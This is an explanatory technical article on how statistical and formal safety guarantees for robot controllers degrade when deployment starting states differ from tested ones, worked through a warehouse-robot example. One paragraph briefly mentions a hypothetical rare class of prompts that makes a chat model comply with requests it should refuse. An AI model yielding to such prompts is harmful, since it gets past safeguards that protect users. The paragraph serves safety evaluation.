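# How safety guarantees weaken when deployment starts in states the training data rarely visited

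## What a safety guarantee assumes about starting states

A safety guarantee for a learned controller is a statement, backed by a proof or a count of trial runs, that the controller will avoid a defined failure. One of its conditions concerns the states the controller starts in. Engineers may test a robot from one mix of starting positions and then deploy it from another. Whether the guarantee still holds depends on the kind of guarantee and on how much the mix has changed. Learned controllers are especially vulnerable to this problem. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists poor performance in unfamiliar settings among the well-known weaknesses of neural-network controllers.

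### States, policies and a warehouse robot

The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. A *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. A *policy* is the rule, now usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. An *episode* is one run of the policy from a starting state to an end, and H is the number of steps in it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) defines the set-up by the states, the actions, the probability of moving to each next state after a given action in a given state, a reward for each step, the length H, and a *start-state distribution*, which supplies the first state of every episode. The start-state distribution is separate from the transition probabilities, so one can change while the other stays fixed.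 A state does not have to be physical. In one of the textbook's examples, a conversational agent, the state is the transcript so far.

An imaginary robot carries crates around a warehouse. Each episode is one delivery, and it fails if the robot has a collision or drops its load. Deliveries start in an aisle, at a loading dock or on a ramp. When engineers certified the robot, 90% of deliveries started in aisles, 9% at docks and 1% on ramps (distribution p). At the customer's site, the shares are 50%, 20% and 30% (distribution q). The *certified failure rate* is 1%, which means that at most 1% of episodes fail when the starts come from p.

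Write f(s) for the chance that an episode starting at s fails. The failure rate under p is then

0.90 f(aisle) + 0.09 f(dock) + 0.01 f(ramp).

The certificate caps this sum at 0.01 but puts no useful cap on f(ramp) alone, so a system certified to fail at most 1% of the time can fail 30% of the time at deployment.

Starting states also influence everything that comes after them. The *visitation distribution* is how often each state occurs at any point in an episode, given a policy and a start-state distribution. For episodes of H steps it is

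d(s) = (1/H) × [Pr(s₀ = s) + Pr(s₁ = s) + … + Pr(s_{H−1} = s)],

where s₀ comes from the start-state distribution and the policy chooses the actions from there on. Suppose that a delivery from a ramp spends its first fifth on the ramp and that other deliveries never touch one. Ramp states then make up 0.2% of all visited states under p and 6% under q.

The starting state matters even for the best possible policy. Agarwal and colleagues prove that some policy is the best possible from every start at once, but following it on a ramp can still be riskier than following it in an aisle. Training also only approximates that policy, often most closely where the data were plentiful.

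### Averages, sets and steps

Many guarantees are averages over starts drawn from p. Engineers draw starting states at random, run the finished policy from each and count the failures. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, use this method to certify a simulated car that overtakes on a highway. They draw N starts independently from P₀, a uniform distribution over a ten-dimensional box of positions, speeds and headings, and count the k runs that enter a failure state. Their theorem describes the probability of a safe run by a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution, which has mean (N − k)/(N + 1) and narrows as N grows. Tabbara and colleagues call P₀ the deployment distribution, but the theorem's probability applies to deployment only if starts there also follow P₀.

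In the warehouse example, such a test may include very few runs that start on a ramp. If the robot's true failure rate were 1% or more, it would complete 299 runs in a row without a failure at most 5% of the time, so 299 clean runs support certifying a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. On average, about three of those runs start on a ramp, and in one test out of twenty, none do.

Some average guarantees are worded as if they covered every starting state in a region. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) defines a scenario as a start drawn uniformly from a candidate region together with a random sequence of disturbances, and calls a set of scenarios in which the policy meets its constraints a "safe operating region". Uniform draws support a weaker claim, because if the policy fails in a part that fills a thousandth of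 the region, only about one draw in a thousand will land there. A deployment that always starts in that part gets no protection from the average.

The same dependence appears when a guarantee covers whole environments instead of starting states. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) uses a sample of environments to derive an upper limit on a robot's expected cost in new ones, but it needs a separate extension when the test environments come from a different distribution. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) derives lower limits on a robot's performance from a small number of runs. It justifies measuring again in each new setting on the grounds that distribution shifts change performance unpredictably.

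Another kind of guarantee covers every starting state in a specified set. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, define a system as safe if, from every state in an initial set I, it reaches its goal at some step and avoids unsafe states at every step. The definition does not depend on how often each starting state occurs. The usual proof method is reachability analysis, which *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes as a repeated calculation. The first calculation takes the whole initial set and finds a region certain to contain every state the system could occupy one step later. The calculation is then repeated from each new region until the end of the episode. If none of the regions contains an unsafe state, the system cannot reach one from any start in the set. Because the regions also include states the system cannot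 reach, a failed proof does not show that the system is unsafe.

This guarantee holds for every start in its set, however often each one occurs. If the warehouse robot had a proof for all aisle and dock starts, the proof would still hold for those starts when their shares moved from 90% and 9% to 50% and 20%. The other 30% of deliveries would begin outside the set, without any guarantee.

The set of starting states a guarantee covers can be small. In a robot navigation benchmark that Akinwande and colleagues certify, the robot starts somewhere in a square 0.2 units on a side, with its heading and speed exactly zero, and must get past an obstacle to a goal about three units away along each axis. The guarantee does not cover a robot that is already moving at the start. They also study an emergency-braking system. Earlier work had divided its possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and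 left 3,868 of them neither proved safe nor shown to fail in simulation. The method of Akinwande and colleagues settled 1,116 of these, leaving 2,752 open, more than a quarter of the grid.

The lack of a proof doesn't mean a controller will fail, though. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) reports tests of a controller on starting states sampled from three enlarged versions of the original starting set. Many of the sampled states were outside the original set, yet all 1,000 runs for each enlarged set stayed safe and reached the target. These results are encouraging, but they only show how the controller performs on average when starting states are drawn uniformly from the enlarged sets.

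Set guarantees would remove most concerns about how often each starting state occurs, but they aren't available for every system because the computed regions become too loose as networks grow. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) reports that this kind of verification is limited to controllers with hundreds of neurons, while the planners it studies have millions. It describes statistical methods as weaker but easier to scale. Falsification is a related method that requires less computation and works on far larger systems. Manganaris and colleagues describe it as a search for a single start from which the policy violates its specification. Finding one proves that the policy can fail, but finding none doesn't prove that it is safe.

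The remaining kind of guarantee concerns single steps. In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions, and the natural measure of success is how often its action differs from the expert's. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, write this error rate as ε and measure it over the states that the expert visited. A small ε gives little direct information about how whole episodes end, partly because errors at single steps can build up. ε also depends on the starting states, because they affect the visitation distribution. Suppose the warehouse robot picks a wrong action on 0.1% of level-floor steps and on 10% of ramp steps. If ramps make up 0.2% of the expert's visited states, ε is about 0.12%. If they make up 6%, ε is about 0.69%, nearly six times as high for the same policy on the same floors.

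### New starts, new dynamics and drift

A change in starting states alters which situations occur, but not the outcome of a given action in a given situation. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*. A robot on a ramp at the customer's site behaves as it would have on a ramp at the test site, but more episodes involve ramps. This kind of shift is easier to handle than one that changes outcomes, because whatever the engineers learned about ramps during testing remains true, even if they learned little.

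A change of dynamics alters what actions do. If the robot's tyres wear down, the same braking command in the same place produces a longer slide, and even the aisle results stop being reliable. Guarantees can allow for this too, but they need a limit on how much the dynamics differ. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains a policy on a simplified model and transfers it to the full system. It limits how far the two can differ in one step and uses that limit to derive a lower bound on the probability of staying safe up to a fixed time. The bound improves when the low-level controller follows the policy's commands more closely. The calculation does not require the starting states to change.

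Whether a change counts as a change in starting states or in dynamics depends on what the state includes. If a robot's state leaves out moisture, a wet floor looks like changed dynamics, because situations that look identical now have different outcomes. If the state includes moisture, a rainy week counts as a change in how often wet starts occur. The claim that "only the starts have changed" therefore depends on the state description being complete, which is worth checking when judging a certificate.

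Drift differs from both because the policy causes it. Spencer and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that learns from recordings in which braking at one moment almost always predicts braking at the next. When the car brakes by mistake, that braking leads it to keep braking, and it soon reaches a situation that the human driver never got into. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) also calls this covariate shift. The name is accurate, since the visited states change while the dynamics stay the same, but it is easy to confuse with a change in starting states. Drift occurs even when p and q are identical. In *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026) distinguish a shift caused by the policy from one caused by differences in the environment, and in their analysis both arise with starting states from one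 fixed distribution.

A safety filter, which overrides actions it classes as dangerous, can itself cause drift. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that the overrides change the executed actions and therefore the states a robot visits next. Tabbara and colleagues saw a similar effect in their highway experiments. They had trained five backup policies on episodes in which the backup took over only when danger was predicted at the next step. With a more cautious switching rule, the backups took over earlier, in states they had seldom seen. The worst of the five then had violations in 22% of 50 trials, compared with 2% for the best, and Tabbara and colleagues consider this shift in states a likely cause. Even so, the worst backup was better than none, which led to violations in 46% of trials.

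Whether drift threatens a certificate depends on how the engineers tested the policy. If they ran the finished policy for complete episodes, the results already include any drift it causes, so an average guarantee accounts for that drift when starting states are drawn from p. Tabbara and colleagues therefore add a second stage that certifies the final switching policy on whole runs. Per-step accuracy measured on an expert's states includes none of the drift. Any later adjustment produces a new policy, which may need a new calibration or a correction to the old one. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), an error threshold calibrated under one version of a controller is valid only for that version. Applying it to the next version requires an added allowance, even though the distribution of starting states stays the same.

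### Measuring the distance between p and q

Three quantities describe how far the deployment starts have moved. The most detailed is the *density ratio*, w(s) = q(s)/p(s), which is how many times more common a starting state is at deployment (q) than under the distribution the guarantee was established for (p). Its average under p is always 1, so the shift shows in how much the ratio varies across states, and especially in its largest value. Xiao (2022), in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*, notes that the largest ratio is asymmetric and is finite only if every state that occurs under the distribution in the numerator also occurs under the one in the denominator.

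The *total variation distance* is the largest difference in probability that p and q give to any one event. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |q(s) − p(s)|.

The *chi-squared divergence* is the average of w squared under p, minus 1:

χ²(q‖p) = Σ p(s) w(s)² − 1.

This is also the variance of w under p. Squaring gives great weight to states that have become far more common.

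| Start | p | q | w = q/p | ½ × difference | p × w² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.200 | 0.28 |
| Dock | 0.09 | 0.20 | 2.22 | 0.055 | 0.44 |
| Ramp | 0.01 | 0.30 | 30 | 0.145 | 9.00 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | | 0.40 | 9.72 |

For the warehouse, the largest density ratio is 30, the total variation distance is 0.40 and the chi-squared divergence is 8.72. Ramps account for nearly all of the chi-squared divergence. If the same 40 percentage points had all moved from aisles to docks, with ramps still at 1%, the total variation distance would still be 0.40, but the largest ratio would be only 5.4 and the chi-squared divergence 1.96. The largest ratio and the chi-squared divergence also depend on the direction of the shift. For a robot certified on the customer's mix and then deployed on the original one, they would be 1.8 and 0.66, with total variation unchanged.

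The measures differ most when deployment includes a start that never occurred in testing. If 1% of deliveries at the customer's site began on a lift platform and no certified run had, the total variation distance would rise by at most 0.01, but the largest density ratio and the chi-squared divergence would both be infinite.

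## Calculating what a guarantee loses when the starts change

Suppose a trained policy stays fixed and only the mix of starting states changes, from p to q. The chance of failure from each start s, f(s), is then the same under both. Let R_p be the average of f under p, and R_q its average under q. The certificate guarantees that R_p is at most c, the certified failure rate, but the customer needs an upper limit on R_q.

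*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes how to obtain such a certificate for a policy that a vendor supplies as a sealed program. An episode counts as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget, so a policy can't look safe by ending every episode immediately. The tester runs N independent episodes and uses the number of failures to calculate the Clopper-Pearson limit, an upper limit on the failure rate that holds at the chosen confidence for any N. Repeating the count at several levels of sensor and actuator noise gives a separate limit for each level. If the engineers know p and q, any limit on R_q that follows from R_p ≤ c holds with at least the same confidence as the certificate.

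### Four bounds on the failure rate at deployment

The simplest bound uses the largest density ratio, w_max. Since q(s) = w(s)p(s),

R_q = Σ p(s) w(s) f(s) ≤ w_max Σ p(s) f(s) ≤ w_max × c.

*Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios* (Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) calls this a standard change-of-measure argument and applies it to prediction errors. The bound is the certified failure rate times w_max, so if w_max is finite, a policy that never fails under p also never fails under q.

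Total variation distance gives a bound that adds to the certified rate instead. The difference between the two failure rates is

R_q − R_p = Σ [q(s) − p(s)] f(s).

Only states that are more common under q can make this sum larger, and f is at most 1. The sum therefore cannot exceed the total excess of q over p in those states, which is the total variation distance:

R_q ≤ c + TV(p, q).

The chi-squared bound comes from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. Applied to w and f, with averages taken under p, it gives

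R_q = E_p[w f] ≤ √(E_p[w²] × E_p[f²]) ≤ √((1 + χ²) × c).

The last step uses the definition of chi-squared and the fact that f² ≤ f for numbers between 0 and 1.

None of these three bounds takes account of how close two starting states are to each other. The *Wasserstein distance* does. Imagine p as a pile of sand that someone has to rearrange into the shape of q, where moving an amount m over a distance d costs m × d. The Wasserstein distance W(p, q) is the lowest possible total cost. Suppose also that f is smooth, meaning that starts a distance d apart differ in failure chance by at most L × d. Moving a grain of probability then changes its contribution to the failure rate by at most L times the distance it travels, so

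R_q ≤ c + L × W(p, q).

W can also be defined as the largest difference between a function's average under p and its average under q, over all functions with L = 1. The inequality follows directly from this definition, which is named after Kantorovich and Rubinstein. *Safe Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the definition in a safety constraint that keeps a population of agents close to a reference distribution.

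The episode length H does not appear in any of the four bounds. The probability of an episode is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probabilities of every later action and transition. When the engineers divide the episode's probability at deployment by its probability in testing, the later factors cancel and only w(s₀) remains, however long the episode is. But c and L still depend on the episode length. A longer episode leaves more time for a failure, and for a small difference at the start to grow into a large one, so engineers cannot reuse c or L from a shorter test.

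### The warehouse robot

For the warehouse robot, the largest ratio is 30, the total variation distance is 0.40 and the chi-squared divergence is 8.72. The table applies these values to three possible certificates.

| Limit on R_q | c = 0.01% | c = 1% | c = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio bound | 0.3% | 30% | 150% |
| Total variation bound | 40% | 41% | 45% |
| Chi-squared bound | 3.1% | 31% | 70% |
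| Exact worst case | 0.3% | 30% | 39% |

A robot that fails on every ramp start and on no other has a failure rate of 1% under p and 30% under q, so it reaches the 30% limit for the 1% certificate. No lower limit is possible without more information about f.

With a 5% certificate, the ratio bound is useless. GS and colleagues mention 5% as an example of an acceptable failure rate, and 59 runs without a failure are enough to certify it at 95% confidence. More than half of such tests would include no ramp start. In the worst case, the permitted failures fall on the starts with the highest density ratios. Ramp failures use one of the five percentage points and add 30 points to the failure rate at deployment. The other four points go to docks, which is enough for 44% of dock starts to fail. Docks make up 20% of deployment, so they add another 8.9 points, bringing the worst-case failure rate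 to 38.9%.

Statisticians know this procedure as the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which identifies the best test for deciding which of two distributions produced a sample. Mullhaupt and Peng (2025), in *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with f-Divergences*, study how closely various measures of distance can approximate its answer. One family of bounds reproduces it exactly. For any number γ ≥ 0,

R_q ≤ γc + Σ max(q(s) − γp(s), 0).

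The sum is called a hockey-stick divergence because the graph of the function inside it is flat up to a point and then rises. Setting γ = 1 gives the total variation bound, and setting γ = w_max makes the sum zero and gives the ratio bound. Values in between can give a tighter bound than either. For the 5% certificate, γ = 2.22 (the ratio for docks) gives 11.1% + 27.8% = 38.9%, which is the exact worst case. Mullhaupt and Peng prove that there is always some γ that gives the exact worst case.

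Their general theorem also tightens the chi-squared bound, to

R_q ≤ c + √(χ² × c(1 − c)).

The refinement lowers the limit from 31.2% to 30.4% for the 1% certificate, but only from 69.7% to 69.4% for the 5% certificate, so it helps little where the original bound was loose.

The engineers can also work backwards from the failure rate they want to guarantee at the customer's site. To guarantee a rate below 1% with the ratio bound, they would have to certify a rate below 0.033% on the old mix, which takes about 9,000 runs without a failure at 95% confidence. With the chi-squared bound they would need about 290,000. With the total variation bound no number of runs would be enough, because it adds 0.40 to any certified rate. If they could draw starts directly from the customer's mix, they would need only 299 runs without a failure.

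### Starts that never occurred in testing

One new kind of start, such as the lift platform, makes the ratio and chi-squared bounds infinite. But if 1% of another site's deliveries begin on a lift and the rest follow the certified mix, the total variation bound only raises a certified failure rate of 1% to 2%. The worst case is 1.99%, when every lift start fails and 1% of the other deliveries fail.

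Engineers can combine the two approaches by counting every unfamiliar start as a failure and applying the ratio bound to the rest. If 1% of deliveries at the original customer's site also began on a lift, and the other shares shrank in proportion, the largest ratio among familiar starts would be 29.7. The limit would be 1% + 29.7% = 30.7%, compared with 41.5% from total variation alone.

Drone experiments suggest that leaving a type of start out of the data matters more than changing how often each type occurs. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) builds a warning system from 25 recorded collisions of a simulated quadcopter. The system raises an alert in states that resemble those collisions, and should miss at most 5% of new collisions. The quadcopter tends to hit different pillars depending on whether it starts in the upper or lower half of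 the room. When all the recorded collisions came from lower-half starts, the share of missed collisions rose significantly as upper-half starts became more common, and a bound on that share based on total variation was fairly tight. When a quarter or half of the recorded collisions came from upper-half starts, the share missed stayed near 5% for every deployment mix, so the bound was much too pessimistic.

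The same work proves that the total variation distance between two mixtures is at most half the sum of the absolute differences in their shares, provided that each component stays the same. The warehouse table relies on this condition because it treats "ramp" as one kind of start, which assumes that the customer's ramps resemble the tested ones. If the customer's ramps are steeper, some ramp starts may be entirely new, in which case a density ratio of 30 understates the change.

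A small increase in the failure rate can also mean many more failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a hypothetical kind of prompt that makes up one in a hundred million prompts and is likely to make a chat model comply with a request it should refuse. A test with a million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment with ten billion would contain about a hundred. This difference would barely affect the total variation distance. Engineers also can't rely on extrapolating from near misses. Schwarzer and Niekum tested a method that fits a line to the highest risk scores in a small sample and extends it to predict the highest score in a larger one. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the risk that a response would begin with an offensive word for all eleven language models tested.

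### Choosing a bound

If the starts fall into a few types with known shares, engineers can calculate the exact worst case in a minute and don't need to choose a summary measure. The bounds that use summary measures are useful when engineers know only one number about the shift, or when there are too many possible starts to list.

The ratio bound is best for very low certified rates. It raises a certified rate of 0.01% to 0.3% at the customer's site, while the total variation bound still allows more than 40%. The total variation bound is usually better for high certified rates or when a few starts are completely new.

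Chi-squared is useful when the largest ratio comes from a very rare start. Suppose 40 percentage points of starts move from aisles to docks, and deliveries from a cold store rise from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. The cold store raises the largest ratio to 100, so the ratio bound turns a 1% certificate into 100%. Total variation gives 41%, but chi-squared gives 17% because it gives little weight to a start this rare. The exact worst case is 5.5%, so even chi-squared, the best of these summaries, discards a lot of information.

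Another compromise uses the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the two probabilities and remains finite when a start is new. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) derives a bound from it that requires only the average and variance of a model's losses and an upper limit on them, without access to the model's internals. For the warehouse, this bound weakens a 1% certificate to 35% and a 5% certificate to 48%. In each case, a different simpler bound does better.

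Wasserstein distance suits continuous starting positions. If every test began exactly on a floor mark and every delivery at the customer's site begins 5 cm to one side, p and q have no starts in common. The ratio and chi-squared are then infinite, and total variation is 1. But if moving the start changes the chance of failure by at most two percentage points per 10 cm, L is 0.2 per metre and W is 0.05 metres, so a 1% certificate becomes 2%.

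L is hard to justify. Mullhaupt and Peng point out that Wasserstein distance alone does not measure how easily two distributions can be told apart. Two bell curves with centres two units apart have the same Wasserstein distance whether they are narrow and barely overlap or so wide that they are nearly identical. Weber and colleagues add that finding the exact smoothness constant of a common type of neural network is NP-hard, and that existing certificates of this kind are practical only for small networks. For a policy, the constant also depends on the physics. A robot that starts a centimetre from a ledge may be much less likely to fall than one that starts just over it. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) makes a model smooth by adding random noise to its inputs and averaging the results. The smoothed model's accuracy then falls by at most a known function of the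 Wasserstein distance, but the guarantee does not extend to the original model.

Any mistake in q also affects all of these calculations. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) shows that when engineers use an estimated density ratio to calculate the new failure rate, and outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the result is wrong by at most the ratio's average absolute error under p. If the engineers believed that 20% of the customer's deliveries began on ramps and 60% in aisles, but the real shares were 30% and 50%, this average would be 0.20. An error that large could make a dangerous robot look acceptable.

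### When the learner must also choose a predictor

So far, the policy has been fixed and f has been the same in both places. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, study a harder problem called *domain adaptation*, in which a learner chooses a classifier using labelled examples from one distribution and then applies it to another. In the warehouse, the classifier might predict before each delivery whether it will fail. Their main result, leaving out sampling error, covers every classifier h in a chosen class:

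error_q(h) ≤ error_p(h) + ½ d(p, q) + λ.

Here d is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, between the probabilities that p and q give to the set of cases on which the pair disagrees. The last term, λ, is the combined error on p and q of the best joint predictor, h\*, which is the classifier in the class with the lowest such error.

The proof compares h with h\*. At deployment, the error of h is at most the error of h\* plus the share of cases on which the two disagree. That share can differ between q and p by at most ½d, and under p it is at most the sum of their errors. So the error of h at deployment is at most its error on p, plus ½d, plus λ, which is the sum of the errors of h\* on p and q.

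Ben-David and colleagues use d for two reasons. Total variation counts differences on events that no classifier in the class could pick out, and nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. They can estimate d from unlabelled samples, but the allowance for sampling error is large. If m is the number of samples from each distribution and V is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the class is, the allowance at confidence 1 − δ is

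4√[(2V log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m].

With 10,000 samples from each distribution, V = 10 and 95% confidence, this comes to 0.57. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, so the bound is more useful for explaining what adaptation requires than for certifying a particular network.

The term λ covers failures that comparing the inputs cannot reveal. Suppose the classifier's only input is whether a load is heavy or light. Half of the loads are heavy at both sites, so d is zero. A delivery fails exactly when a heavy load starts on a ramp. The best classifier for the test site predicts that no delivery will fail, which is wrong 0.5% of the time there and 15% of the time at the customer's site. No classifier with this input has a lower combined error, so λ is 15.5% and the bound is 16%. The value of λ is large because the input omits the slope of the floor. Calculating λ requires labels from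 the customer's site, which the engineers usually lack.

### Why a guarantee needs overlap or smoothness

Let A be a set of states that test episodes never visit, at the start or later, and suppose that a share q(A) of deployment episodes starts in A. Suppose also that two worlds are identical except that the policy never fails from A in one and always fails from A in the other. In both worlds, actions have the same effects in testing as at deployment.

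Test results have the same distribution in both worlds, so any method that calculates a guarantee from them gives each possible limit with the same probability in both. In the world where the policy always fails from A, the true failure rate is at least q(A), so a method with 95% confidence must give an upper limit on the failure rate of at least q(A) in at least 95% of tests. It must then do so just as often in the other world, where the policy is perfectly safe from A. If every deployment episode begins in A, then q(A) = 1, and the method must give the uninformative limit of 100% in at least 95% of tests.

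Smoothness can rule out the world in which the policy always fails from A. Suppose the chance of failure changes by at most L per unit of distance between starts. If every state in A is within a distance r of a start from which the policy never fails, the chance of failure in A is at most L × r, so the policy can't always fail there when L × r is below 1. Overlap between the test starts and A also helps, but only if the tests include starts in A. If 1% of test starts are on ramps, a test of 299 runs has about a 5% chance of including no ramp starts, in which case the two worlds look the same. If one test start in 10,000 is on a ramp, that chance rises to about 97%.

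*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that covariate shift guarantees little on its own. In one of its examples, points are evenly spaced along a line. The training distribution contains only odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target distribution contains only even-numbered points, all labelled 1. No point changes its label, so this counts as covariate shift. Any interval has nearly the same probability under both distributions, which makes d tiny for classifiers that split the line at a threshold. Yet the best threshold for the training points misclassifies almost every target point. The Wasserstein bound allows for this failure. If the spacing is ξ, then W = ξ, but L must be at least 1/ξ because neighbouring points have opposite labels, so the bound adds at least 100%.

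They also prove that covariate shift together with a small d is not enough for successful adaptation, and neither is covariate shift together with a small λ. In both cases, for any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling of the target points gives the learner an error of at least 50% with probability at least one half. The proof is another two-worlds argument, in which two labellings agree on all the training data and disagree on every target point, so any classifier's errors under the two add up to 1. A small d and a small λ together are enough. The theorems assume that the learner has no labelled examples from the target, so they would no longer apply after even a few test runs at the customer's site.

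Adaptation can require many samples even under stronger assumptions. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the total number needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs increases, even if some classifier in a small class makes no errors on the target. Most of the samples can be unlabelled, however, and these are often much cheaper to collect.

### Sharper results on covariate shift

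Many earlier results assumed that the density ratio had a maximum. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) reports that ratios without one are quite common. It also finds that their tails are crucial for controlling errors after a shift, where the tails describe how often very large values occur. Theorists have therefore looked recently for measures that remain useful when the ratio is infinite.

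*A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov, 2026) assumes that the function to be learned is smooth. It compares the data distribution p with the target distribution q using a *transfer function*, the average of p(x)^(−γ) under q. This average is large when q often produces cases that are rare under p, and it usually becomes infinite above some value of γ, called γ\*. For a learner with n examples from p and none from q, the average squared error under q falls roughly as n^(−γ\*), or at the ordinary rate for smooth functions if that is slower.

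For example, suppose a robot starts x metres from its charger, where x is at least 1, and the density of x is proportional to 1/x³ in the data and 1/x² at deployment. Long distances are then more common at deployment, and both the largest ratio and the chi-squared divergence are infinite. But γ\* is 1/3, so the error still falls roughly as n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−2/3) without the shift. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data instead of about three times.

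The theory requires p and q to vary gently, a condition that excludes even the bell curve. It also covers learners that have some data from q. In some cases, combining data from p and q reduces the error faster than using the better source alone.

Kalavasis and colleagues replace smoothness with a limit on complexity. If both the true function and the learned one are polynomials of degree k, and q belongs to a broad family of single-peaked distributions called log-concave, the squared error under q is at most a constant times

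(largest value of p/q)^(2k) × (squared error under p).

The ratio here, p/q, is the reverse of w, so it can stay small when q includes cases that p never produces. If p is uniform over half of a region and q is uniform over all of it, the largest value of p/q is 2, and for quadratic functions the factor is 16 times the constant. The two-worlds argument doesn't apply here, because two polynomials of low degree cannot agree over half the region and then separate abruptly.

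Kalavasis and colleagues trained a polynomial and a six-layer neural network on the same wave-shaped function, using data from a small rectangle, and then compared their predictions over a much larger square. The polynomial stayed accurate over a significant part of the area outside the rectangle, while the network failed completely there. Robot policies are usually neural networks, so engineers who want to extend a guarantee to unfamiliar starts need either a separate argument that the chance of failure changes gradually or test runs from those starts.

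## Following the loss through an episode

The bounds for a fixed policy left out episode length because the certificate already covered complete episodes. Length matters when the evidence concerns single steps, such as how often a policy picks a wrong action, because engineers must add up the possible losses over an episode. It also matters when training stopped because the policy had little left to gain from one set of starting states, and engineers want to know how much it could still gain from another.

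### States that tests reached only in mid-episode

A state that rarely starts an episode may still be common in the middle of one. Suppose the robot is in state s at step t in a share m of test episodes, and let g(s) be the chance that it fails in the remaining H − t steps. Episodes that reach s at step t and then fail make up a share m × g(s) of the total. That share can't exceed the certified failure rate c, so

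g(s) ≤ c/m.

If s occurs at a given step in 2% of episodes and 1% of all episodes fail, the chance of failure over the remaining steps from s can be as high as 50%. It reaches 50% when every failure follows a visit to s at that step. If the share of episodes that visit s at that step is smaller than the share that fail, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless.

The visits can come at different steps, provided that the policy ignores the step number. If m is the share of episodes that reach s with at least K steps left, then by the same argument applied to the first visit, the chance of failure within the next K steps is at most c/m.

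In the warehouse, only 1% of test deliveries start on a ramp, so a 1% certificate allows the robot to fail from every ramp start. But suppose 2% of test deliveries are on a ramp at step 20 of 100. Those deliveries then have an average chance of at most 50% of failing in the remaining 80 steps. If the customer's ramp starts resembled those step-20 states, they would add at most 15 percentage points to the failure rate over the first 80 steps, instead of 30.

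Episodes that start in a state may not resemble test episodes that pass through it. A robot crossing a ramp in mid-delivery is already moving, while one that starts there is standing still, so they are in different states even at the same spot. If the policy remembers earlier observations, its memory is also part of the state, and a robot at the start of an episode has none. For a group of states such as "ramp", the bound limits only an average, weighted by how often test episodes reached each ramp state. Because a test episode that reaches s after t steps has t fewer steps left, the bound also leaves out the last t steps of a full-length episode that starts in s.

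The visits must come from the finished policy. Earlier versions may have crossed ramps often during training, but if the finished policy learned to avoid ramps, its visits provide little evidence about them.

### The performance difference lemma

Theories of policy training often use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 instead of a fixed episode length H, so that a reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which takes the place of H. For γ = 0.99, this sum is 100, equivalent to an episode of 100 steps.

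The *value* V_π(s) is the average discounted reward that a policy π collects from state s. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) multiplies it by 1 − γ so that it never exceeds the largest single-step reward, which is 1 in the examples here. The *advantage* A_π(s, a) is the change in value if the robot takes action a once in state s and follows π afterward.

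The performance difference lemma uses these one-step comparisons to compare two complete policies. Run a new policy π′ from a start s₀, and let r_t be the reward at step t. The new policy's value is the average of

(1 − γ) Σ γ^t r_t.

Adding and subtracting the old policy's value V_π(s_t) at every step turns this into

V_π(s₀) + Σ γ^t [(1 − γ) r_t + γV_π(s_{t+1}) − V_π(s_t)].

The two expressions are equal because each V_π(s_{t+1}) cancels the value subtracted one step later. Given the state and action at step t, the average of the bracket is A_π(s_t, a_t). Let J_D(π) be the average value of π over starts drawn from a distribution D. Then

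J_D(π′) − J_D(π) = E[Σ γ^t A_π(s_t, a_t)] = (average of A_π over the visits of π′) / (1 − γ).

The last average uses the discounted visitation distribution d(π′, D), which gives a visit at step t the weight (1 − γ)γ^t.

This formula uses the old policy's advantages in the states that the new policy visits. Engineers training a policy can easily measure its advantages in the states it visits now, but how far it falls short of the best policy depends on its advantages in the states the best policy would visit.

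### Training from one set of starts and deploying from another

A *restart distribution* μ is a distribution of starting states that engineers choose for training, for example by resetting a simulator. Suppose training from μ produces a policy π with little left to gain, meaning that no choice of actions has an advantage of more than ε when averaged over the states π visits from μ. Kakade and Langford calculate how far π can fall short of the best policy, π\*, when episodes start from another distribution, D.

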